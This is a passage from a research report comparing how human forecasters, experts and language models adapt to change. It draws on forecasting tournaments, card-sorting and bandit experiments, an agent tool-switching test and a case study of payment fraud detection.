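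The people and the AI systems also answered different questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and that 57 of their market questions have since resolved. The AI systems answered questions from many later rounds. To adjust for difficulty, the contest subtracts the market price's Brier score on each question from the forecaster's score. The superforecasters beat the market price by 0.017 and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022, so the AI's lead is 0.005, far smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

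Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a human baseline from 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise often. The Institute had already conceded that its comparison grows less reliable with time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The objection is especially strong for this report's question, because people who forecast only once can't show how well they adapt.

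### Reading the price

Another objection is that a forecaster can do well on market questions by copying the market price. ForecastBench gives its participants a market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which, as Epoch AI explains, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. Dominus calculated that submitting the market price participants saw would score 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so both seem to have improved on that price, but most others didn't. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none was clearly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The comparison with the market is demanding because it uses the price on the day the forecast was due, which was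 ten days newer than the one participants saw.

The two prices also give a rough idea of how fast information goes stale. On the same questions, the older price had a Brier score of 0.084 and the newer one 0.077, so ten days without news raised the error by about 10%.

The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasoning, so the objection applies to both sides. A forecast close to the price isn't proof of copying either, because two good forecasters will often agree. But copying matters a great deal for the question of who adapts faster. When news breaks, traders react and the price moves. A model that then reads the price has borrowed their revision. (Some of those traders may be AI systems themselves. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi.)

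Models seem to do worse than markets when they can't see the market price. Ye and colleagues kept prices out of the prompt, and the best of their 12 models scored 0.546 against the market's 0.498. Most of their questions had more than two possible answers, so these numbers aren't comparable with the Brier scores above. Traders could also read sources that weren't in the models' news collection.

Good Judgment gives an example from a Financial Times test of forecasts of US interest-rate decisions. The AI system did about as well as the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters kept their probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but a single case is weak evidence, because a forecast of 100% gets the best possible score if the event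 happens and the worst possible if it doesn't.

### Questions that suit a machine

Good Judgment also objects to ForecastBench's questions. ForecastBench treats whether July 2026 will be the warmest on record as a market question, but a forecaster can answer it largely from climate data. Decision-makers often ask about new situations with little data. The Institute agrees that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, so it attaches more importance to market questions.

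de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, offers a partial reply. A skilled forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, de Neufville has come to think that hard-to-quantify judgment matters less than it seemed to. People often use judgment because a full analysis would take too long. A model can do in half an hour research that would take de Neufville a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

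This helps most when the relevant facts exist but are tedious to find. After a change, some of those facts don't exist yet, and a long series of past data may describe the old environment. A contest made up mostly of stable series would therefore be a poor test of adaptation, even if its scores were fair.

### Ten professionals and ten bots

Metaculus avoids some of these problems because its people and bots answer the same new questions each season. In the spring 2026 round, ten professional forecasters had three days for each of 99 questions and could discuss them. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' answers, though they may have found prices for similar questions elsewhere. Metaculus combined the professionals into one team and the ten bots with the best results on other questions into another.

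The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20.03 points a question. Metaculus estimated that a lead that large would occur between equal teams about 1 time in 100,000. By spring 2026 the lead had fallen to 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points in the summer round.

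A lead of 20 points is like giving the right answer a probability of 80% when the other team gives it 65.5%. A lead of 0.26 is like 80% against 79.8%. The summer result was not statistically significant (two-sided p = 0.935). In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's contests as ones that professionals won by a large margin, but the two rounds published since then have largely removed that support.

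Four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The near tie applies only to very good bots, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

The bots' gains don't show that any one system adapts quickly, because their makers could switch to newer models during a season. Almost all the leading bots used recent versions of GPT-5. Metaculus' *FutureEval* also reports that winning bots used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1 for the others, and that searching repeatedly tends to work better than searching once. Better models and better research would raise scores even if the world hardly changed.

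### Experts who forecast AI

AI has changed quickly enough to test how well skilled people forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

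The errors in mathematics were larger. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

Todd's forecasts were also too low. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last, so Todd often chose a number about halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is a reasonable way to treat a change that might be noise, but it produces forecasts that are too low for as long as the doubt lasts. By Todd's account, the mistake was corrected by the end of 2025, which would make the recovery time about a year.

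A single acceleration could explain most of these misses, so they are less independent than they look. Some people also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

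Todd's comparison has no AI group, so it can't show that people adapted more slowly than machines. A language model with a training cut-off in 2024 would have learned mostly from the years of slower progress, and might have made the same mistake or a worse one.

### How long does a revision take?

Tournaments measure forecasters' accuracy but rarely how long they take to revise a forecast after news. Metaculus scores each forecast once, when the question closes. A professional who revises a forecast within ten minutes of a resignation gets the same score as one who does so two days later, provided both revise before the deadline.

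This can change who seems to adapt better. Suppose news raises the true chance of an event from 20% to 70%. A forecaster's expected extra Brier loss is the squared distance from the true chance, so anyone still at 20% loses 0.25 for each hour of delay. A bot revises after 1 hour but only to 50%, and then loses 0.04 an hour. A person takes 12 hours but goes all the way to 70%, for a total loss of 3. The bot's total loss stays below the person's until about 70 hours after the news, but a contest that scored only the forecasts held at a single moment after the first 12 hours would put the person ahead.

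No published study seems to have measured how long skilled people and AI systems take to revise their forecasts after the same piece of news. Yuan and colleagues came close by comparing revisions over the same period, but they measured the direction and size of the revisions, not their speed.

The best indirect evidence on speed comes from Yang and colleagues, who compared models' forecasts with market prices at different times before 1,367 events were settled. Overall, the best model, GPT-5, scored about the same as the market (0.184 and 0.187). Several models did better than the market when the outcome was still far off, but the market did better in the last hours. Yang and colleagues think this is because prices reflect breaking news faster. However, 76% of the events were in sports, where some markets stay open during play. A trader watching a match sees a goal at once, while the models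 had only what a search had found before they made their forecast.

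## How people and language models give up an old rule

A forecaster who reads that a minister has resigned knows what has changed, but at work the only sign of a change is often that a familiar rule starts to give wrong answers, which could also be bad luck. People and language models make *perseverative errors* when they keep applying a rule after feedback has shown that it no longer holds.

### People speed up, but not enough

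In *Learning the Value of Information in an Uncertain World*, Behrens and colleagues (2007) had people choose repeatedly between a blue and a green option. In a stable phase of 120 rounds, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase, one colour was correct 80% of the time, but the usually correct colour switched every 30 or 40 rounds.

The researchers used the choices to estimate each person's *learning rate*, the fraction of a surprise that goes into the next estimate. If someone gives blue a 70% chance and blue comes up, the surprise is 30 points. A learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate to 73%, and a rate of 0.3 raises it to 79%. With a high rate, estimates follow real changes quickly but also shift more in response to chance outcomes. People had higher learning rates in the volatile phase. The ideal learner described earlier also gives new cases more weight when the target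 moves faster.

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, found that people don't adjust far enough. Their participants watched ten balls drawn one at a time from a box of mostly red balls. Before each draw, a box of mostly blue balls might permanently replace it. After each draw, participants estimated the probability that this had happened, and they earned more money for accurate answers. The chance of a swap ranged from 2% to 20% per draw, and the colour mix in the boxes ranged from 60–40 to 90–10. Participants knew both numbers.

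Suppose the first ball is blue. With a 2% chance of a swap and a 60–40 mix, the odds of a swap rise from 2:98 to 3:98, a probability of about 3%. With a 20% chance and a 90–10 mix, they rise from 20:80 to 180:80, or about 69%. The participants' answers differed much less than these probabilities do. Participants overreacted when swaps were rare and each ball was weak evidence, and underreacted when swaps were common and each ball was strong evidence. Massey and Wu call this *system neglect*, because people focus on the latest signal and give too little weight to the system that produces it.

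An analyst with this habit would change their mind too readily in a job where conditions are stable and too slowly in one where they change often. Massey and Wu's participants also had the advantage of knowing how often changes came and how informative each ball was, which an analyst rarely knows.

### Experts and the familiar answer

The people in these experiments did not have years of practice to unlearn. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for trusting an experienced person's intuition. The environment must contain regular links between visible cues and later outcomes, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those links through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein agreed on these conditions although Kahneman had long documented errors of judgment and Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who make good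 decisions in seconds.

A change in the environment breaks the first condition, at least for a while. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so an expert may feel as sure just after a change as before it. Misleading feedback can even strengthen a false rule. They repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor checked patients by feeling their tongues, without washing hands in between, and so gave them the disease.

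In *Reconsidering the Trade-off Between Expertise and Flexibility*, Dane (2010) proposes that as people gain expertise, their ideas about a field become more detailed and more tightly connected, and therefore harder to change. He calls this *cognitive entrenchment*. He expects less of it among experts who work in changing environments and among those who spend time on tasks outside their field. If he is right, a fraud analyst should be less entrenched than an expert in a field where the rules rarely change.

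Dane's paper is theory, but an earlier experiment by Frensch and Sternberg (1989) supports it. They had bridge players play against a computer under altered rules. Superficial changes, such as new names for the suits, did little harm. Changing who leads each round, which disrupts strategy, hurt the experts more than the novices, partly because the novices had less strategy to lose. As with the AI and the human team at the start of this report, the experts' larger drop doesn't mean they played worse than the novices afterwards.

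Chess allows a more precise test. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave strong players positions with two winning solutions, one familiar and one shorter but less well known. Many players found only the familiar solution, though they could find the shorter one when a small change to the position ruled out the familiar one. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* tracked players' eyes and found that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the solution they had already found, even though they reported looking for a better one.

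In a companion paper, *Inflexibility of Experts*, the familiar solution lowered experts' performance to roughly that of players three standard deviations weaker, but the best players were the least susceptible. This counts against the idea that rigidity simply grows with skill, and it fits the earlier point that veterans' knowledge includes how to respond when the usual approach fails. However, the old move still wins in these positions, so the players had no error to alert them, whereas a rule that has begun to fail produces errors that people can notice.

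### Doctors' years in practice

Medicine offers the most evidence on experience in real jobs. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) reviewed 62 evaluations of how the quality of doctors' care varies with their years in practice. In 32, more experienced doctors performed worse on every measure. In another 13, they performed worse on some measures, and experience was unrelated to performance on the rest. Thirteen found no link, two found that performance rose with experience and then fell, and only two found that it rose on any measure without later falling.

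Many of these evaluations tested doctors' knowledge or checked whether they followed current guidelines. Those guidelines often reflect recent changes, so the tests partly measure how well doctors have kept up. They are less useful for judging overall skill, since a doctor can miss a new guideline and still be better than a beginner at noticing that a patient is seriously ill.

The review also can't separate the effect of a doctor's age from the effect of when the doctor trained. A doctor who was 60 in 2005 finished medical school around 1970. If that doctor prescribes an outdated treatment more often than a 35-year-old colleague, the doctor may have learned it in 1970 and never given it up, people may learn more slowly as they age, or medical schools may have taught less well in 1970. Only the first explanation involves stale experience. Comparing older and younger doctors at one moment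 can't distinguish these explanations, because all the 60-year-olds trained at about the same time.

Later studies of patients' survival have had more mixed results. *Physician Age and Outcomes in Elderly Patients in Hospital in the US* (Tsugawa et al., 2017) compared hospital doctors who are assigned patients largely by who is on duty, which makes the comparison fairer. Within 30 days of admission, 10.8% of patients died when their doctor was under 40, and 12.1% died when the doctor was 60 or over. Among doctors who treated many patients, age made no difference. Seeing new cases regularly may keep these doctors' experience current, though they may also differ from other doctors in other ways. A 2018 study by some of the same researchers found slightly lower death rates among the patients of older surgeons. Surgical skill may go out of date more slowly than knowledge of drugs.

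### More errors of one kind, fewer errors overall

Psychologists often use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to see whether someone can give up a rule. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports how 120 people and five language models did on a 64-round version. The player matches an item to one of four cards by colour, shape or number of symbols. The player is told whether each match was right, but not which of the three features counts. After eight correct answers in a row, the rule changes without notice.

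The people took part at two Chinese universities in 2024, and the average age across the whole study was 19. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all from 2024 or early 2025. Four of them made significantly more correct matches than the people did, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the people. But those four made more perseverative errors than other errors, while people and DeepSeek-R1 made fewer.

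Both results can be true because the second concerns the mix of errors. Suppose a model makes 12 errors, 8 of them perseverative, and a person makes 24, 10 of them perseverative. Two thirds of the model's errors are perseverative and only 42% of the person's, but the person has made more errors of both kinds. The main difference is the person's 14 other errors, which come from lapses of attention or losing track of which rules they have tried.

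Even a perfect player would have a high share of perseverative errors by this count. Li and colleagues count errors that come from applying an old rule after a change, and this appears to include the first one, which nobody can avoid. After that error, two possible rules remain, and the player picks the wrong one half the time. A perfect player would therefore make one perseverative error and, on average, half an error of another kind after each change. Two thirds of the errors after a change would be perseverative, even though the player abandoned the old rule as fast as possible.

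Li and colleagues also fitted a learning model to the choices. The four language models that beat people reacted more strongly than people did to both being right and being wrong, which is hard to reconcile with a special tendency to keep an old rule.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models, mostly from 2025, on card sorting. It measured how often they chose a rule that feedback had already rejected since the last change, a stricter measure that leaves out the unavoidable first error. In text, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never chose a rejected rule. Gemini 3 Pro did so on less than 1% of the turns where it could have, and Claude Sonnet 4 on less than 3%. Among weaker models, Qwen3-VL-235B returned to a rejected rule on 73% of such turns in the easier version, and GLM-4.5V went from 2% with three possible rules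 to 68% with four.

Haznitrama and colleagues also tested 11 people, and their results suggest that part of the models' advantage over people comes from having a written record. A language model receives its earlier answers and their results as text on every turn, while a person normally has to remember them. The score for each rule was 5 divided by the number of guesses needed to reach five correct answers in a row. In the text version with three rules, people averaged 0.815 from memory and 0.859 when they could see their past answers, while GPT-5 averaged 0.848. With four rules, the figures were 0.792, 0.825 and 0.815. With so few people, these gaps are too small to show whether people or GPT-5 did better, but they give little sign that either is better at dropping the old rule itself.

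### Sticking with the better machine

Models can look much more rigid in bandit tasks, the slot-machine games described earlier. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between two planets that might hold gold. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds under each setting. When both planets paid out 25% of the time, people in an earlier study split their choices about evenly, but in 90% to 97% of games with the least random settings, the models chose one planet at least 80% of the time. After a round without gold, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets only 3% of the time and GPT-4.1 9%.

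This stubbornness did not reduce the models' payouts, because both planets were equally good. When one planet paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models mostly stayed with the better one. At the same settings, GPT-4.1 earned 73.2 payouts per game and Gemini 74.2, compared with an average of 75 for always choosing the better planet. A player who switched after every failure would earn about 62.5, so ignoring most failures is right in a stable environment where outcomes depend partly on luck.

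The odds never changed in this study, so it can't show how long the language models would have taken to respond to a change. The learning model that Wang and colleagues fitted allows a rough estimate. It assumes that a player tracks the value of each planet and picks the higher-valued one more reliably when a number called the *inverse temperature* is higher. Suppose a player with a learning rate of 0.25 values the good planet at 0.75 and the neglected one at 0. With an inverse temperature of 5, the player tries the neglected planet about 2% of the time. If the planets then swap odds, the value of the formerly good planet falls, on average, to about 0.37 after five more visits, and the chance of trying the other planet rises to 14%.

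But 5 was the highest inverse temperature the fitting procedure allowed, and nearly all the estimates were at that limit, so the true value may be higher. At 15, the chance of trying the other planet after those five visits would still be only 0.4%. The same choices in a stable game therefore fit both a player who would recover within a few dozen rounds and one who would hardly recover at all.

Wang and colleagues also limited each answer to a single token, roughly a short word or part of one, so the models couldn't reason in writing before choosing. Haznitrama and colleagues let their models reason for up to about 4,000 tokens a turn. This difference, along with the different tasks, may explain some of the contrast between the two studies.

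### When the better choice reverses

Other studies do change the odds. An early one tested Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that its developers trained further on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had Centaur play a bandit game in which one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swapped after round 50. Centaur reacted weakly to the swap, and in some of its 32 games it never switched machines. Llama without the extra training reversed more clearly. In card sorting, Centaur also made substantially more perseverative errors (sorting by the old rule after it has changed) than people did.

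Centaur had done well in an easier test, where it predicted a player's next choice from that player's earlier choices. Most choices repeat the last one, so a program that always predicts a repeat will usually be right. And once the player has switched, the record given to the model includes the switch. When Centaur plays alone, it has to make the switch itself. A company that tests a model on experts' stored decisions could also overestimate how well the model adapts, because the experts did some of the adapting in those records.

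*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested small models built to choose quickly from a fixed list of options, the kind a company might use to route requests or block unsafe ones. Two of them improved a lot within about 20 rounds of a reversal. Intern-Decision, with 4 billion parameters, chose the new best option 42% of the time in the first five rounds after a reversal and 91% in rounds 15 to 19. Jev, a commercial model, rose from 37% to 85%. Several others were still near 50% in the later rounds. Minitaur, a smaller model trained, like Centaur, on human choices, chose the same option in all 800 rounds. Each model played only ten games and no people were tested, so these results don't show whether people would have recovered faster.

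Hou's card-sorting results include 75 people. They were right 50% of the time, while the seven open models were right between 25% and 32% of the time, hardly better than guessing among four cards. The most accurate of these models, Nox, also made the most perseverative errors, on 33% of all turns compared with 7% for people. Laya made them on only 15% of turns, but random guessing gives 17%, and Laya was no more accurate than guessing. A model that never learns a rule can't keep using it after it changes, so a low rate of perseverative errors means little without knowing the model's accuracy.

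These were small models giving instant answers. On 74 decisions from two of the participants' sessions, recent Claude models that could reason first got 47 to 49 right (64% to 66%), compared with 19% to 43% for the open models. The sample is small and the models answered in different formats, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the results suggest that stronger models can do what the small ones can't. Reasoning didn't help every model, though. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, got 31% right when it chose directly and 26% when it wrote out an answer first.

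Reasoning also takes time. In another of Hou's tasks, Llama needed about 3 seconds to write out an answer and 0.04 seconds to choose directly. A company that must approve a payment while the customer waits may have to use the faster, more rigid kind of model.

### One mistake, and what it says about the rest

Some changes affect many cases at once, and a learner who understands this can correct all of them after a single error. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, designed a task with this kind of change. The player sees one of four nonsense words, such as "baf", answers left or right, and wins $25, $5 or nothing. After 15 to 32 rounds, all four correct answers flip without warning. A player who learns each word separately has to make a mistake on all four, while one who has grasped that the answers flip together makes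 one mistake and immediately switches the other three.

Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing this kind of inference if the player was right more often than chance in the round right after the first error. They compared 41 sessions by people with 27 by commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 328 by open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. People showed inference significantly more often than the models. Larger open models showed it more often than smaller ones, and the commercial models generally did better than the open ones.

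In the sessions that did show inference, people were right more than 90% of the time on that next round and models about 80%. Zeng and Wang picked these sessions for good performance on the same round, so the gap is less informative than it looks. The results across all sessions are more informative. In those, the open models used for further training were right only 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from chance, so on average they were still leaning towards the old answers.

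Training the language models on records of the same kind of task raised their accuracy on that round to 77%. The nonsense words changed from session to session, so the models had become better at handling such reversals in general. People may have learned something similar long before the experiment. Zeng and Wang give the example of moving between computers that scroll in opposite directions.

The broken fraud rule at the start of this report has this structure. An analyst who learns that one automated order came from an honest customer's shopping agent can suspect that the rules about typing speed and skipped pages are wrong too. A model that learns each sign separately would need new cases for every rule.

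### Tools that quietly stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) uses a task closer to ordinary work. An AI agent schedules meetings using three groups of tools that look equally useful, but only one group works at a time. At set points during a long session, that group starts to fail and another starts to work. The agent isn't told about the change, but it sees at once whether each call succeeded. Ye ran the test 16 times for each of four models from 2026. The table shows the share of turns after the second change on which the agent completed its task.

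| Model | Same tools keep working | Earlier tools work again | New tools start working |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

The first column shows how each model did when nothing changed, since some failures have nothing to do with the change. Gemini, for example, failed on a fifth of those turns. Compared with this baseline, a switch to new tools lowered GPT-5.5's score by 11 percentage points and the two weakest models' scores by about 40 each.

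GPT-5.5 kept completing its tasks mostly by trying every group of tools. After new tools started to work, only a quarter of its calls went to them, and the rest went to tools that failed. An agent that always calls all three groups will complete its task whichever one works, but this strategy would be much less attractive if each call cost money or if the tools did something that can't be undone.

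Ye gave the agents a short instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to change groups after a failure. Ye's main measure multiplies together the shares of calls that went to the working tools after each change, so 50% after each of two changes gives 0.25. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, while MiMo's and Gemini's barely changed. The two stronger models could evidently adapt to a changing environment, but they didn't do so efficiently without the instruction.

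The same instruction would be bad advice if good tools sometimes failed by chance. An agent following it would switch after every failure, a strategy that earns 62.5 payouts instead of 75 in the two-planet game. Ye proposes tools that fail at random as a next step. This would test judgment much better, because an agent would have to work out whether a failure was due to chance.

This study has no human comparison. A person who had scheduled 40 meetings with the same tool might also try it several more times before trying something else, or might complain to a colleague and learn that the service is down.

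### Groups that change too much

Unwillingness to change is only one way to adapt badly. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) studies a game in which each player picks a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. Players can't talk or see one another's numbers. After each round, they learn whether the total was too high or too low and, in half of the games, by how much. A game ends after 15 rounds if the group hasn't won.

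Maini and colleagues compared 18 groups of 2 to 17 people, from a 2011 study, with groups of the same sizes made up of older language models (DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Each group played five games in which it learned only the direction of the error and five in which it learned the exact error. When people learned only the direction, they needed 0.91 fewer rounds with each new game, or about 3.6 fewer by the fifth. When they learned the exact error, they needed 0.57 fewer rounds with each new game. Most groups of models showed no clear improvement, and Gemini got worse under one setting.

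Some of the models had less room to improve. When groups of two or three were told only the direction of their error, DeepSeek-V3 needed an average of 6.7 rounds if it reasoned first, while people needed 9.3. When groups were told the exact error, people did better than the best model, needing 4.3 rounds compared with 5.0.

The models' typical fault was changing their numbers too much. Suppose ten players' numbers add up to 20 less than the target. If every player adds 20, the total overshoots by 180. If each adds 2, or one adds 20 and the rest keep their numbers, the group wins. On average, groups of people corrected about 77% of the error in the next round, while groups of models corrected about 139% and so tended to overshoot. In the largest human groups, 19% of players kept the same number for a whole game when they knew the exact error, but no model player did. Keeping an old answer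 can help a group because the other players can adjust to a number that stays the same.

The target stays the same within a game, but each player's environment still changes because the other players keep changing their numbers. A workplace with several AI agents could have the same problem after a real change. If fraud rises and ten agents each tighten their checks enough to deal with all of it, customers will suffer. The remedy may be simple, since a small Qwen model learned to keep its number more often when Maini and colleagues rewarded it for doing so. The models tested as players all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may also need less help.

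### From a short game to a job

Card sorting meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions almost perfectly. The rule links each item to an answer, and the feedback is immediate and always right. A single "wrong" after a run of correct answers proves that the rule has changed, unless the player made a mistake. Li and colleagues also told players in advance that the rule could change. The test therefore leaves out much of what makes a change at work difficult, which is noticing that it has happened.

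Uncertain feedback alone makes a large difference to how soon a rule should be given up. Suppose a moderator's rule is right 90% of the time, would be right only 60% of the time after a change, and has a 2% chance of already being out of date. An error is four times as likely if the rule is out of date. One error raises the chance that the rule is out of date to only about 8%, two in a row to 25%, three to 57% and four to 84%. A sensible moderator would keep the rule through the first two errors, yet in a card-sorting test the second error would count as perseveration. The models that react strongly to every "wrong" might do worse with uncertain feedback than their card-sorting scores suggest, unless they also adjust for the noise.

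The games also don't test the kind of experience that experts have. Li's players were young students learning a new game, and they had followed each rule for only eight correct answers, while an expert may have followed one for twenty years. The chess and bridge results show that long practice can make a person slower to see an alternative, so experts may give up an old rule more slowly than the students did. Experts could also be faster, because they might know why a rule would change, and the students did not.

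The models' old rules were just as shallow. They came from a few lines of text earlier in the session, and a model can read the correction alongside them. A rule learned during training may be harder to replace, just as some models repeat outdated facts even after learning the new ones.

Even among language models, card sorting predicts little about related tasks. Haznitrama and colleagues compared their ten models' scores on the harder text version with their scores on a test of switching between different tasks in one conversation. The correlation was 0.24, which could easily be due to chance with only ten models. Scores on their whole set of tests, which also covers abstract patterns and working memory, had a correlation of 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, so the set may mostly measure general capability.

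Failure in these games is more informative than success. A model that can't drop a rule after being told plainly that the rule is wrong probably won't drop one when the feedback is late and unreliable. The best models of 2025 and 2026 pass the games, at least in text, when they can read their past results and reason about them, and most people pass too. The games are therefore little help in predicting whether people or models would drop a rule sooner in a real job.

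## Payment fraud: who learns of a new scheme first

In card sorting, the player finds out after every turn whether the answer was right, but a bank that approves a card payment may not find out for weeks whether it was fraudulent, and for some payments it never does. The bank's analysts and its fraud model also get much of their information from each other, so it is hard to say which adapts faster.

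### From the first payment to the retrained model

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a system like the one their industrial partner used. Automatic checks and simple rules decide within moments whether to authorise a payment. A model then scores the authorised payments, and analysts check the highest-scoring cards by phoning their owners. Any other payment stays unlabelled until the customer disputes it or enough time passes (a month, for example) for the bank to assume it was genuine.

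Their later data contain about 185,000 payments a day, and they assume analysts can check 100 cards a day. Suppose a new scheme adds 50 fraudulent payments a day, each on a different stolen card, and one of the 50 scores high enough for an analyst to check.

| Time | What happens | What the analysts know | What the model can learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| First moments | The bank authorises the payment and the model scores it | Nothing | Only cases from before the scheme |
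| Day 1 | An analyst phones the owner of one card | One payment was fraudulent | One fraud from the scheme, once the bank retrains the model that night |
| Day 3 | An analyst notices a third similar case and writes a rule | There is a new scheme | Three frauds |
| From about day 30 | The bank has the disputes from the first days | Roughly how big the scheme is | Up to 50 frauds for each day of the scheme |

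Here the analysts recognise the scheme almost four weeks before the disputes are in, but only because the model gave them the right cards to check. If they picked 100 payments at random, they would need 37 days on average to find a single case. Their own rules wouldn't help much, since rules cover only schemes already discovered. Without the analysts, the model would have no labels from the scheme until about day 30.

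A small change in the model's scores can also change how fast the analysts seem to learn. If all 50 payments score slightly lower, the analysts see none of them, and no one learns of the scheme until the disputes arrive. If ten score high, the analysts might recognise the scheme on the first afternoon. The time that either the analysts or the model take to learn of a scheme therefore depends partly on the other's performance.

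None of the studies discussed here measured how long analysts and a model each took to detect the same new scheme. A good test would compare at least three versions of the system: one in which analysts and the model work together, one in which the model gets no labels from analysts, and one in which analysts choose cases without the model.

Analysts can change their rules without waiting for a model to be retrained, and according to Nesvijevskaia and colleagues, banks mostly adapt by revising rules by hand. But a rule usually combines only a few features of a payment, while a model can use many at once.

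### Quick labels and late labels

The analysts' labels arrive quickly, but they are few and cover only cards that already looked risky. The late labels cover nearly every payment but describe older fraud. If a bank pools the two, the analysts' labels have little influence, because a week of checks covers 700 cards while eight days of late labels cover nearly 1.5 million payments.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one model on the quick labels and another on the late ones, then averaged their fraud probabilities. If one model gives a payment a 90% chance of being fraud and the other gives it 70%, the combined estimate is 80%.

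They tested this on more than 75 million online payments with European cards. The paper describes the data as covering three years, but the two data sets, from 2013–14 and 2014–15, add up to 432 days. For each day, the researchers revealed the true labels for the 100 cards that the system ranked highest, and they released the remaining labels a week late. These are the results for 2014–15:

| Labels used for training | Share of alerted payments that were fraudulent | Chance of ranking a random fraud above a random genuine payment |
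|---|---|---|
| Late only | 57% | 94% |
| Quick and late, pooled | 61% | 91% |
| All labels from the past week, without delay | 63% | 96% |
| Quick only | 73% | 87% |
| Quick and late, trained separately | 77% | 94% |

No bank could match the third row in practice, because it would have to check every payment the same day. Training separately instead of pooling raised the share of correct alerts from 61% to 77%, and from 54% to 75% in the earlier data.

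Fresher labels explain only part of the gain. Removing the one-week delay raised the share from 57% to 63%, but the quick labels did better still, despite being far fewer. One likely reason is that they come from the same kind of risky-looking cases that the model has to put in order at the top of its list. The comparison isn't exact, because the quick labels also came from 15 days rather than 7. But a model trained only on risky-looking cases is the worst at telling fraud from ordinary payments, as the last column shows.

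The combined system's performance also fell less after a sudden change. The researchers created such changes by joining payments from pairs of months that weren't consecutive. After the join, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 7.7% for the combined system and by 12.5% for the model that used only late labels.

Averaging may still work badly for a new scheme. On day 3 of the example, the quick-label model might give one of the scheme's payments a 95% chance of fraud, while the late-label model, which was trained without any such cases, gives it 5%. The average is 50%, which is probably too low to put the payment in the top 100 of 185,000. The researchers found that adjusting the weights every day hardly improved the results, but they measured this on all fraud, most of which was presumably familiar.

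No analysts took part in the experiment, so the simulated checks were always correct and never late. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also conclude that more checks lead to better detection, but most of the improvement probably came from looking further down the list, not from better training. The score is the number of fraudulent cards found, divided by the most that the analysts could have found. When the number of cards checked went from 100 to 300 a day, the combined system's score rose from 0.40 to 0.48. The late-label model improved just as much, from 0.26 to 0.35, although its training labels don't depend on how many cards analysts check.

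### Schemes that raise no alert

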